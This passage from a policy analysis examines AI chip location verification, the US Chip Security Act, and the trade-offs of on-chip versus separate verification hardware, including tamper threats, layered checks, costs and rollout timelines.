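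Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another arrangement, in which neighboring systems regularly confirm one another's presence. These checks show only that the systems are still together, not where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group at once. They would catch a thief who takes a few servers, but a smuggler who controls the entire data center could move everything and would need to explain only the interruption.

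### The 2024 estimate and CSET's assessment

Delay-based checks for AI chips go back to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS proposal by Brass and Aarne. They concluded that a version using only software on the chips looked feasible in the near future. They expected it to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

A more cautious assessment came in September 2026 from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compares ways of locating chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It finds ping-based checks and physical inspections the most feasible. It rates pings as more robust than inventory software, video inspections, inspections by mail and other methods, and as more cost-effective and easier to scale than physical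 inspections.

CSET recommends using both, with a central ping system to find suspicious chips and inspectors to investigate them. It expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial." This is less optimistic than the 2024 figure, but Brass and Aarne priced a software scheme, while CSET's system also needs inspectors. CSET concludes that location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

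Who runs the system also affects how much protection it gives. A landmark can't be used to prove a chip's location if a smuggler operates it, or if it isn't where the verifier thinks it is. CSET wants a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security to run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. It would also make one body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, because otherwise each owner of a resold chip might assume that someone else was checking it. That body could be the bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

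CSET proposes letting each company choose its own method at first. After a testing period, the bureau could require the methods it judged most suitable or continue to let companies choose.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have also moved from one required method to a choice of several. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every chip it covered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote the bill and approved the new text in March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

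The March text allows a year and calls for methods that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable." Facility inspections, company certifications and ping-based checks would all be acceptable. Readings differ on who would choose among them. The Heritage Foundation says the company would choose, with the Commerce Department able to require further measures, while Rehman reads the text as leaving the choice to the department.

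The department would have to write a rule requiring chip owners or sellers to report when a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip was where it should be. They would also have to report evidence of tampering or a faked location. Rehman regrets that another provision, a central record of every exported chip's location and user, is optional. Without such a record, the bureau would struggle to tell which unresponsive chips were missing.

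New hardware could take much longer. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if it chose to. If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the requirement might not come until late 2030.

The Chip Security Act is now part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed adding three chip bills to it (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the full text, which a senior House Republican released on December 8, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Four days earlier, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales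 to China* (Faisal, 2026) had described the measure as "location tracking or inventory monitoring." That wording suggests that shallow methods would qualify.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, though the House had not yet voted.

### What the industry says in public and in private

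The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November. He said that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes the interview and adds that, according to Foster, Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the remark.

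A supporter's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence of what Nvidia thinks. Still, the association's objection is hard to accept in full, because the March text would let a company comply by having someone count its chips. The objection is stronger against pings, which nobody has yet used on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners have a reason to cheat. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence shows that it can collect location reports from overseas customers, but not that the reports would stay accurate if a smuggler tried to falsify them.

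Nvidia has also disputed the need for tracking. When MIT Technology Review asked in October whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, the company didn't answer directly, but replied that governments and the press had found little diversion, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. In December, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

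Other critics worry about side effects. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The ping contains only a random number and a signature, and Transformer notes that it exposes neither the chip's exact position nor the data it is processing. The risk lies more in the added firmware, which could contain flaws like any other code. The bill has also raised fears of a remote off-switch, but Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require one.

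Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* doubts that anyone could track chips in real time on a large scale, and adds that a chip's location means little without its context. The second point holds even if the location check is perfect, because a chip can stay in its declared rack in Malaysia while a customer in China rents it over the internet. The Commerce Department announced a rule on such remote access on November 16, and the defense bill would require export licenses for it. Enforcing either takes evidence about who is using the chip, which a landmark's timing measurements can't provide.

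Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect.

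## Whether deeper placement protects better, and against whom

The license check that Foster wants could run in new silicon, in firmware or on a separate device. The usual argument for silicon considers only attacks by the operator, who has the machine and can open it. It holds that signals inside a chip are harder to alter than signals on a board, that a mechanism close to the computation can read more of it, and that the operator can't easily remove a part the chip needs in order to work. All of this is at least partly true, but other parties may also attack the mechanism or have reasons to distrust it.

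### The premises and their limits

In a 2024 description of Titanium, the security hardware in its data centers, Google says a rogue technician with physical access could freeze a memory module and take it away to read, plug a malicious device into a server, attach a debugging tool to the motherboard, or tap a network cable. Locked doors aren't enough, because technicians have legitimate reasons to open machines. Google therefore follows the principle that "the perimeter is the silicon package." It distrusts every connector, circuit board and cable outside the package, and relies on keys inside the package to encrypt and authenticate data.

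This is good evidence that the package is a sensible place to stop a technician. It is weaker evidence about treaties, because Google is the operator, designs its own motherboards and decides which software its machines may run. A foreign government checking Google's conduct would gain little from a perimeter that Google controls. A verifier can also limit physical access with seals, cameras and inspectors. The premise is strongest where none of these is available, as with exported chips in a country that refuses inspections.

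Google also gives an example of why signals are safer inside a chip. A security chip on the motherboard checks firmware that reaches it over a fairly slow connection, and an attacker who tampers with that connection can get around the check. A root of trust inside the processor doesn't have this exposed connection. Google uses both, with a design called Caliptra inside the processors and a separate chip called Titan on the motherboard.

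An attacker can still affect a buried circuit through its power supply, or learn its secrets from the power it draws. Ansari notes that well-funded non-state groups can buy the equipment for such attacks. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough for Petrie's security blocks once designers add glitch detectors and circuits that hide variations in power. If these additions doubled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would take up 1% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%, so the objection affects the design more than its feasibility.

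Baker and colleagues support the third premise. They think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, whereas power readings leave room for hidden work even under favorable assumptions. But a verifier can have access to a chip's memory without knowing what the numbers in it mean. An operator could disguise a forbidden model's weights as harmless output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that none arrives from outside. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator declare which parts of memory hold the weights and the data, and that software on the chip compare the declaration with how data moves during the job. They list detecting disguised weights and data among the unsolved problems.

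The operator could also add altered chips to a cluster of compliant ones. The altered chips would exchange data without logging it, while the compliant chips logged their own work accurately. To prevent this, each compliant chip would have to require a signed certificate from neighboring chips before working with them.

Petrie and Aarne agree that a mechanism spread throughout a chip would be harder for an attacker to disable. But it would also be harder for an outsider to audit and for engineers to transfer to other chips. As a compromise, they propose a self-contained block on the die with a published design, though an auditor would still need to confirm that the rest of the chip depends on it. Baker and colleagues point out that an open-source security block could be a decoy that is built correctly but not connected to anything that matters.

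### What an inspector can learn from a finished chip

A hardware trojan is a backdoor built into a chip's circuits. Levine, in *The Die is Cast* (2020), explains that someone in the supply chain could insert one during design, fabrication or assembly. The change may be very small, such as an attacker at the factory altering the chemical treatment of some transistors. A semiconductor company may have more than 16,000 suppliers, which gives many people an opportunity to insert a trojan.

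Inspectors have several ways to look for a trojan, each with a gap.

- **Testing the chip's functions.** They can feed the chip inputs and compare the outputs with its specification. This can reveal a change to a known function, but an added circuit may stay inactive until it receives a particular input. If that input is 128 bits long, trying every possibility at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.
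- **Measuring power and timing.** They can compare the chip with a copy they trust. But no two chips come out of a factory exactly alike, and the normal variation can hide a small trojan. A suspicious government may also have no trusted copy.
- **Taking the chip apart.** They can remove it layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. This is the most thorough method, but it partly or completely destroys the chip.

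Levine concluded that no test could show for certain whether someone had tampered with a chip. Harack and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about leading-edge chips, and add that nobody knows how to prove that two such chips are identical. A government could therefore take dozens apart, find nothing, and still not know what is in the ones it plans to use.

Destroying and examining a random sample of chips helps against some attacks. As with sealed enclosures, 300 chips would probably be enough to catch a maker that had altered 1% of a large shipment. At $30,000 each, they would cost $9 million. If the maker had altered every chip, one would be enough, provided the examiners recognized the change. They might not recognize a backdoor that was part of the official design, because the chip would match that design. Baker and colleagues therefore say the verifier has to confirm that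 the chip matches its design and, separately, that the design contains no backdoor.

Examiners could finish the first task faster if they had enough chips to destroy. For a chip with 100 layers, they could strip 100 copies to different depths and scan all the layers at once. The second task requires the design files, which contain some of the industry's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues expect the companies and their governments to intensely resist any inspection that would reveal those secrets.

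They describe two ways around the problem. The parties could supervise the design and manufacture of a chip together, if someone finds a way to do this without revealing trade secrets. Or they could use simpler chips for verification, since inspectors can reliably photograph a single-layer chip made with much larger features. Such a chip would be slower than a leading-edge one. That matters little for a device that signs an occasional report, but it could seriously limit a guarantee processor that has to repeat some of an AI chip's calculations.

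### Flaws that stay in the silicon

A manufacturer can often repair firmware with an update, but it can't update a circuit. Some firmware is equally permanent because the factory writes it into read-only memory. Researchers have found a flaw in the read-only code that starts Apple devices. Ansari relays a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if a hardwired cryptographic method becomes obsolete, users have to replace the hardware. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

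Designers can make such flaws less likely by leaving more of the mechanism in firmware. The security module in the CNAS proposal would keep the chip from running until the user had installed the latest updates that fix flaws. But whoever signs those updates can also change what the chip does. A fixed circuit prevents anyone from secretly changing it later, but also from repairing it.

The record of hardware security is mixed. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024, Intel counted 55 newly discovered vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Such counts partly reflect how hard people look, so a high number doesn't necessarily mean that a product is unusually weak. The iPhone's record is more encouraging. Users often removed Apple's software restrictions in the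 early to mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for years.

Baker and colleagues, who collected these examples, think AI chips have had less scrutiny. Security researchers told them that hardware companies rarely invite leading laboratories to attack their products. At the time of their 2025 report, Nvidia said it had no program to pay outsiders for finding flaws. In 2024, CNAS had proposed a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of AI chips.

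The damage from a flaw depends on whether an attacker can reuse it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker spends $20 million to find a firmware exploit that then costs $50 per chip to apply. Unlocking 1,000 chips would cost about $20,000 each, but unlocking 100,000 would cost only $250 each. A physical attack that always cost $20,000 per chip would cost $2 billion for 100,000 chips. Moving a mechanism deeper may not help, because it can make the physical attack more expensive without affecting the exploit.

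A separate device has an advantage here because its owner can replace it without discarding the AI chip. Both sides can also help build it. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same design, which should be as simple as possible and open to inspection. Besides taking samples apart, the operator could watch the devices being made and keep them off the internet. That last step would also stop the verifier from sabotaging many devices at once with a signal.

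Petrie and Aarne worry that a state could use its place in a joint design project to plant a subtle weakness. It might favor an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat, for instance, or a circuit that leaks signals electrically under certain conditions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated security devices have a poor record too, but they argue that the makers of a small device can put security first, whereas the makers of an AI chip also have to compete on speed.

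### Whose side the maker is on

CNAS makes the most favorable case for on-chip governance. It notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features, which phones use to block unauthorized apps and some video games use to catch cheats. It also argues that governance does not require secret monitoring or back doors, because chips could produce verifiable claims and run under licenses that the user knows about. But it doesn't consider current products ready for hostile settings, since their designers rarely planned for a well-funded attacker with physical access. CNAS would start with firmware licenses on some exports, then add tamper evidence, and work toward chips that need fewer inspections.

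It makes recommendations to American policymakers about chips that American companies design and allied countries help to make. In that setting, the verifier can trust the maker, and the suspect is a foreign buyer. Nobody can fully inspect the silicon, but in this case that is mainly a problem for the buyer.

But if China wants to verify what an American company does with Nvidia chips, the operator and the maker are on the same side, so China would have reason to doubt even a signature from deep inside the chip. The United States would face the same difficulty with Chinese chips in a Chinese data center. An untrusted maker could hide a backdoor or, as Baker and colleagues observe, publish false specifications. If a chip were really 20% faster than its data sheet stated, the operator could use the difference for undeclared work without creating a discrepancy in the verifier's accounts.

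Baker and colleagues are referring to this harder case when they call the security challenges of on-chip verification severe. They still include it as one of six possible layers, and think better chips might eventually make it trustworthy. Harack and colleagues place more emphasis on hardware that both sides can verify, and want designers either to arrange joint production or to keep leading-edge chips outside the trust boundary. Petrie and Aarne take a position between these views and CNAS's. They expect integration into the chip or board to give the best security, but favor a small, separate processor because outsiders could audit it and use it with chips they distrust.

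All four papers agree that silicon is hard for an operator to alter. They differ mainly in whom they assume the verifier can trust, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The table compares a mechanism on the die with a separate device that both sides have checked.

| Possible attacker | What it might do | Mechanism on the die | Separate, jointly checked device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Alter or bypass the check | Strong against tools, but one reusable flaw may open every chip | Easier to disconnect or deceive, so it needs a sealed enclosure |
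| Maker | Hide a circuit or misstate the chip's speed | Weak, because the maker also builds the mechanism | Stronger, if the device doesn't rely on the chip's own reports |
| Verifier | Spy on the operator or shut its chips down | Hard for the operator to rule out | The operator can take samples apart and control what the device sends |
| Outsider | Steal a model or sabotage the chips | Strong, if data leaves the package only in encrypted form | Can encrypt network links, but adds another device to attack |

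Deeper placement clearly protects better only in the first and last rows of the table. Even there, the advantage depends on the quality of the design, as the 2025 attacks on confidential computing showed.

### China's questions about the H20

The situation in the third row of the table became a diplomatic issue in 2025. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. The regulator asked the company to explain alleged backdoor risks and provide supporting documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or shutdown technology.

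Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later published its case against kill switches. One of its examples was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to decrypt messages, and researchers found flaws in the scheme. Nvidia also rejected a comparison between kill switches and the features that let people locate or erase their phones remotely. It argued that the phone features are optional software under the user's control, while a hardwired switch would be a permanent weakness outside it.

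The argument is persuasive against a secret switch, or one that a single government controls. It is weaker against a published mechanism that the buyer accepts as a condition of sale, which is closer to what CNAS proposes. But the buyer would still have to believe that the published mechanism was the only one. Nvidia could not have proved this by handing over a few H20s, because Chinese engineers could have found nothing in them and still suspected the rest.

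Even if everyone knows exactly what is in the chip, control over it remains a concern. Ansari expects importing states to resist remote disablement because it would give a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, power over the importers' infrastructure. International nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work with the consent of member states and can't switch off a reactor remotely.

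Baker and colleagues describe a license that would let the verifier monitor chip use without being able to block it. The operator would own the only chips able to approve licenses, and the verifier would monitor every message to and from them. The operator could approve any request, but it couldn't run a large hidden cluster without the verifier seeing the requests. The operator would keep spare approval chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the first set. An exporting state might be unwilling to give up the power to stop a violation, but rivals may be more likely to accept this arrangement than one with a veto.

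### Smugglers, companies and states

Ansari sorts adversaries into companies, well-funded non-state groups and states, and argues that calling a device "tamper-proof" means little unless you name which of them it has to stop. A large smuggling operation best fits the second group, and deeper placement helps most against it. Smugglers can keep a chip for as long as they like, and no inspector will check the seals, so tamper evidence is nearly useless. But the verifier usually trusts the chip's maker, and the smuggler needs every chip to work for a paying customer. If a diverted chip sells for $10,000 more than a legal one, an attack that costs $15,000 per chip makes smuggling unprofitable. This protection fails if the smuggler can buy a reusable exploit, or if the customer is a state with its own laboratories.

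A company has more to lose from being caught. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats to involve only a few trusted employees, because others might report it. It would probably prefer a method it could explain as a mistake, such as exploiting a known firmware flaw or reading an ambiguous rule generously. Ansari thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot could handle most attacks at this level. Adding thousands of circuits to every die would do little to stop a company from exploiting an ambiguous rule. For domestic regulation, existing chip features and occasional inspections may therefore provide most of the benefit.

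States are the hardest case, and opinions differ on what they could do to finished chips. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a highly capable state to edit thousands of chips one by one. Petrie and Aarne think a state in open breach of a treaty might turn such work into a routine process. Without measurements, the answer depends heavily on the assumed speed of the work. If one machine could unlock one chip a day, 100 machines would need 100 days for 10,000 chips and about 27 years for a million. If each machine could unlock ten chips a day, a million would take less than three years.

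Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from a state, because a backdoor inserted in design or manufacturing spreads to an entire production run. A deep mechanism would offer no protection if it came from the same factory. A state could also use such a backdoor for sabotage. Petrie and Aarne imagine one that disables chips on a signal or at a set time, or that introduces occasional errors to slow a rival's research. They model the errors on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program.

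Ansari therefore reserves the standard of tamper evidence for states. Against companies and non-state groups, cheating only has to cost more than complying.

### How imperfect checks combine

Since no single mechanism protects against everyone, most proposals use several. If two checks each miss 20% of violations and fail for unrelated reasons, the share that both miss is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

Google protects the data on its storage drives in two ways. Its data centers have metal detectors that can catch someone carrying a drive out, and it encrypts the drives as if the detectors didn't exist. A thief has to defeat both to read the data, and getting past the detector doesn't help with the encryption.

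The gain disappears if one weakness defeats both checks. With a completely shared weakness, the two together miss 20%, the same as either one alone. A partial overlap is also costly. Suppose half of each check's misses come from a common cause, such as a stolen key, which defeats both in 10% of violations. In the other 90%, each check misses one in nine for its own separate reasons. Together they miss:

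10% + 90% × (1/9)² = 11%

A third check that relies on the same shared key would lower this only to about 10%. Replacing the key would lower it far more.

On an Nvidia GPU, a firmware license and a signed record of the workload both depend on Nvidia's signing key and the same secure boot process, so an attacker who gets altered firmware past that process may defeat both. A signed record and an electrical current probe owned by the verifier would be a better pair. The operator would have to defeat both the GPU's internal security and the seals around the probe, and skill at one is of little use for the other. The pair would still share a weakness if both reported to the same computer, because the operator could break into it.

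Miss rates can also be multiplied only when the checks can catch the same violation. Baker and colleagues compare a verification system to a chain, in which the weakest task sets the strength of the whole. If one check covers declared work and another searches for hidden data centers, an operator can pick whichever is easier to evade. If each check has a 20% miss rate, the operator has a 20% chance of escaping, rather than the 4% that multiplying would give. Even when two checks cover the same violation, the operator will look for a method that both are likely to miss, so miss rates from ordinary tests may be too low.

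More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of the two checks wrongly accuses an honest operator in 1% of months. If the verifier investigates whenever either one raises an alarm, it will open a needless investigation in about 2% of months. If it waits until both do, that falls to 0.01%, but a violation now escapes whenever either check misses it:

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36%

That is worse than using only one check. A sensible compromise might be to ask questions after one alarm and send inspectors after two.

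People can provide a check that is largely independent of the hardware. Three of the six layers in the report by Baker and colleagues rely on them: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. These could be especially useful against a dishonest chipmaker, whose tampering is hard to detect in a finished chip. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. But a government could assign the job to a small, loyal team, and as AI takes over more of the work, there will be fewer people who could report it.

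## What each depth costs in money, performance and time

Combining several checks gives more protection, but each one adds costs. The operator may lose computing speed, the verifier may have to employ inspectors, and both may have to wait years for new chips. Published figures cover only some of these costs, and most are estimates by the people who proposed the mechanisms.

### How much an operator might tolerate

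Petrie and Aarne put the highest tolerable cost increase at 1–2% ordinarily, 5% under regulation, and 20% with high-level political support. These numbers are only a rough guide, because they give them in a footnote and don't cite a survey of operators.

Two recent figures can be used to convert the percentages into dollars. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running language models on cheap secondhand GPUs, reports a $600,000 quote for a system with eight Nvidia B200s, or $75,000 per GPU including its share of the server and networking. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center on the ground costs $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run.

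| Ceiling | Per B200 | Per one-gigawatt data center |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $750 | $350–600 million |
| 2% | $1,500 | $700 million–1.2 billion |
| 5% | $3,750 | $1.75–3 billion |
| 20% | $15,000 | $7–12 billion |

A mechanism's total cost, including lost speed, has to fit under the ceiling. An operator that loses 1% of its chips' output has to build about 1% more data center to make up for it, which would cost $350–600 million at a one-gigawatt site. A 1% rise in all the site's running costs would add only about $10 million a year, so a small slowdown can cost much more than the electricity a mechanism uses.

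### Design work and parts

Petrie and Aarne set out a plan for an outside group to develop a working FlexHEG for $10–100 million. It would have a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor on the network card, and software that checks the chips' work automatically. Their task estimates add up to roughly 52–92 person-years, not counting integration. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that labor would cost about $16–28 million. A larger budget could also pay for test chips, security testing and integration.

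How much this adds to the price of a chip depends on how many chips share the cost:

$100 million ÷ 1 million chips = $100 per chip

$100 million ÷ 10,000 chips = $10,000 per chip

The design work would add about 0.1% to the price of each B200 if its cost were spread over a million chips, and 13% if it were spread over 10,000. A mechanism in a mass-market product can therefore have design costs that would be prohibitive for a special device used at a few treaty sites.

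Nobody seems to have published a comparable budget for new circuits in a leading AI chip. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* notes that the 2024 CNAS report estimates how long the work would take but not what it would cost. For the chip designer, a late launch could matter more than the engineers' pay. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a three-month delay would leave buyers with about 10% less performance per dollar while they waited. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because the gains come mainly when new generations of chips arrive.

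The added hardware looks cheap. Petrie's off-switch circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, or perhaps 1% with stronger protection. A guarantee processor that could keep up with one of a Blackwell chip's 192 computing units would need about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. These shares don't translate directly into prices, but O'Gara and colleagues think the percentage increase in price could be small because leading AI chips are already so expensive.

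### Lost performance

One of the few measurements is the 1.0–7.5% of throughput that Nvidia's Blackwell server lost to confidential computing while answering requests. To make up for a 7.5% loss, an operator would need:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.075) = 1.081 times as many chips

The feature costs nothing to install but can be expensive to use. At a one-gigawatt site that did only this kind of work, expanding the data center by 8.1% would exceed the 5% ceiling and cost $2.8–4.9 billion. At the lower end of Nvidia's range, the cost would be within the ceiling for ordinary circumstances.

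Encryption takes more computing power the closer the physical barrier is to the die. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would use about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the broader network and 11% for traffic between the die and its memory. Dedicated circuits could encrypt the data without slowing the AI job, but they would need extra space and power. Authenticating only a random part of the traffic would take fewer resources and could detect altered data, but it would not keep the data secret.

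An interlock also has to keep up with each new generation of chips. All the traffic passes through it, so a doubling of network speed could require a new interlock, whereas a sensor that only measures power could stay in use for longer.

### Repairs, staff and secrets

Meta's experience with Llama 3 gave an upper estimate of 0.15 hardware faults per chip per year. If one fault in ten required a replacement and nobody could open the enclosure, the operator would lose 1.5% of its chips a year, or 6% over four years, at an average cost of $1,125 per chip per year. If every fault were permanent, losses would exceed the 5% ceiling in four months. For sealed hardware, the share of faults that staff can fix remotely may therefore matter more than the price of the enclosure.

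The only official staffing figures are for the Chip Security Act. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, for work such as writing rules, processing license applications and finding unlicensed exporters. The total would be $12 million for 2026–2031.

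The office also expects the bill's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year. That figure covers only the duty of some companies without export licenses to supply information, because the relevant law does not count conditions on an export license as a mandate. It does not include what the security mechanisms would cost chipmakers. An amendment text from June, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require an analysis of that cost.

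Inspectors are much more expensive per chip at small sites. Suppose a verifier keeps a team of five at a data center for four years and pays each of them $240,000 a year:

5 × $240,000 × 4 = $4.8 million

That is about 0.01% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data center, 0.9% of the price of 7,200 B200s, and 13% of the price of 500. If developers respond to inspections by spreading their work over many small sites, they also make the inspections harder to afford.

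Disclosed secrets have no market price, but Petrie and Aarne describe ways to reduce the loss. The operator could keep its logs on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and hand them over only after an incident. Alternatively, a regulator could receive the logs after a delay, when they would be less useful to competitors. Automated checks would also save skilled engineers' time, but a false alarm might force a developer to reveal a harmless job to show that it did nothing wrong. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead show that a different harmless job triggers the same alarm.

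Checks would be simpler if the hardware accepted work only through approved software tools, which could exclude forbidden operations or require developers to declare a model's size in advance. But developers would have to adapt their code to these tools.

### The wait for new silicon

The one to four years that Petrie and Aarne allow for adding circuits to all leading chip designs are only the first part of the delay. (Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but some sources say a major change takes about three years from design to rollout.) After the new chips go on sale, the older generation would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to an analysis by Epoch AI. The total is:

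1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the least

4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the most

The count starts when the manufacturer begins active work. If that happened in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. New silicon can therefore no longer meet Petrie and Aarne's goal of having FlexHEG in large-scale use by 2027. They set that goal because data centers built between 2025 and 2030 may still house frontier AI development years later.

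In 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop its proposed on-chip mechanisms. Ansari cites the same researchers as estimating that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The agreement with Petrie and Aarne's estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aarne worked on both estimates. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* would cut about a year from the CNAS timeline for the most secure versions because of progress since 2024. It also notes that CNAS seems to assume that chip companies would lead the work, which they have not done so far for tamper protection.

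Newer evidence suggests that chips may stay in use longer than these estimates imply. O'Gara and colleagues assumed that an AI chip lasts around three years, or is upgraded every two. But CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago, because demand has outgrown the supply of better chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* adds that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips under long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for years.

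New chip generations take over sales much faster than they replace the chips already in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* found that the Blackwell generation had largely displaced the H100 and H200, and that one Blackwell model, the B300, already accounted for most of the computing power Nvidia sold. A mechanism built into a new generation could therefore be in most newly sold chips within a year or two, while millions of older chips kept working without it.

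### How much computing power would be covered

A simple calculation shows how quickly new chips would dilute the old ones. Suppose the world's installed computing power multiplies by *g* each year, every new chip carries the mechanism, and all the old chips stay in use. After *t* years, the total has grown from 1 to *g*ᵗ, while the old chips still provide 1. The uncovered share is:

1 ÷ *g*ᵗ

If computing power doubles every year, *g* is 2, and the uncovered share after three years is 1 ÷ 2³, or one eighth. Slower growth leaves a much larger share uncovered.

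| Yearly growth (*g*) | Uncovered after three years | Time until less than 10% is uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 2.1 years |
| 2.5 | 6% | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 12.5% | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 | 30% | 5.7 years |
| 1.2 | 58% | 12.6 years |

Recent growth has been near the top of the table. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Its newer figure of 2.5 is for growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, not in the total stock. If the stock grew from 1 unit to 3 in 2025, buyers added 2 units. If sales then grew 2.5 times, buyers would add 5 units in 2026 and bring the total to 8, so *g* would be 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7. If sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, *g* would gradually approach 2.5.

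But sales may not keep growing so fast. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Suppose sales stayed at 5 units a year after 2026, and every chip sold from then on had the mechanism. After three years, the uncovered share would be:

8 ÷ (8 + 3 × 5) = 35%

If sales instead kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would be about 6%.

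The calculation also assumes that every chip designer adopts the mechanism. If 10% of new computing power came from designers who didn't adopt it, 21% of the total would be uncovered after three years of doubling, and the uncovered share would never fall below 10%. An agreement with Nvidia alone would leave much more uncovered. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, with as much combined computing power as 2 million H100s.

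Even if chips without the mechanism are a small share of the total, they can still provide a large amount of computing power. If the stock of AI chips doubles every year and the new design takes three years, there will be eight times as many chips without the mechanism as there are AI chips today before the first new chip arrives. Three years after that, the old chips would provide only one eighth of the world's computing power, but still eight times as much as all AI chips provide today. This is why O'Gara and colleagues consider it especially valuable to have mechanisms that engineers can add to existing chips.

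### Adding mechanisms to existing chips

A retrofit avoids the wait for old chips to leave service. Petrie and Aarne estimate two to four years for a firmware update, the same as for an easily fitted device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Physical inspections could start immediately, and the paper argues that more access to data centers can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. The Chip Security Act also allows for technology that isn't ready. In the passage Rehman quotes, its one-year deadline applies only to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law.

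The labor of installing a device looks manageable. A data center with 7,200 GPUs, four to a tray, has 1,800 trays. If each tray took an hour, one technician would need 1,800 hours, or about a year. At the same rate, the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would take about 5 million hours, or a year's work for 2,500 technicians. The verifier would also need to supervise the installation, since the operator could tamper with a device before it was sealed.

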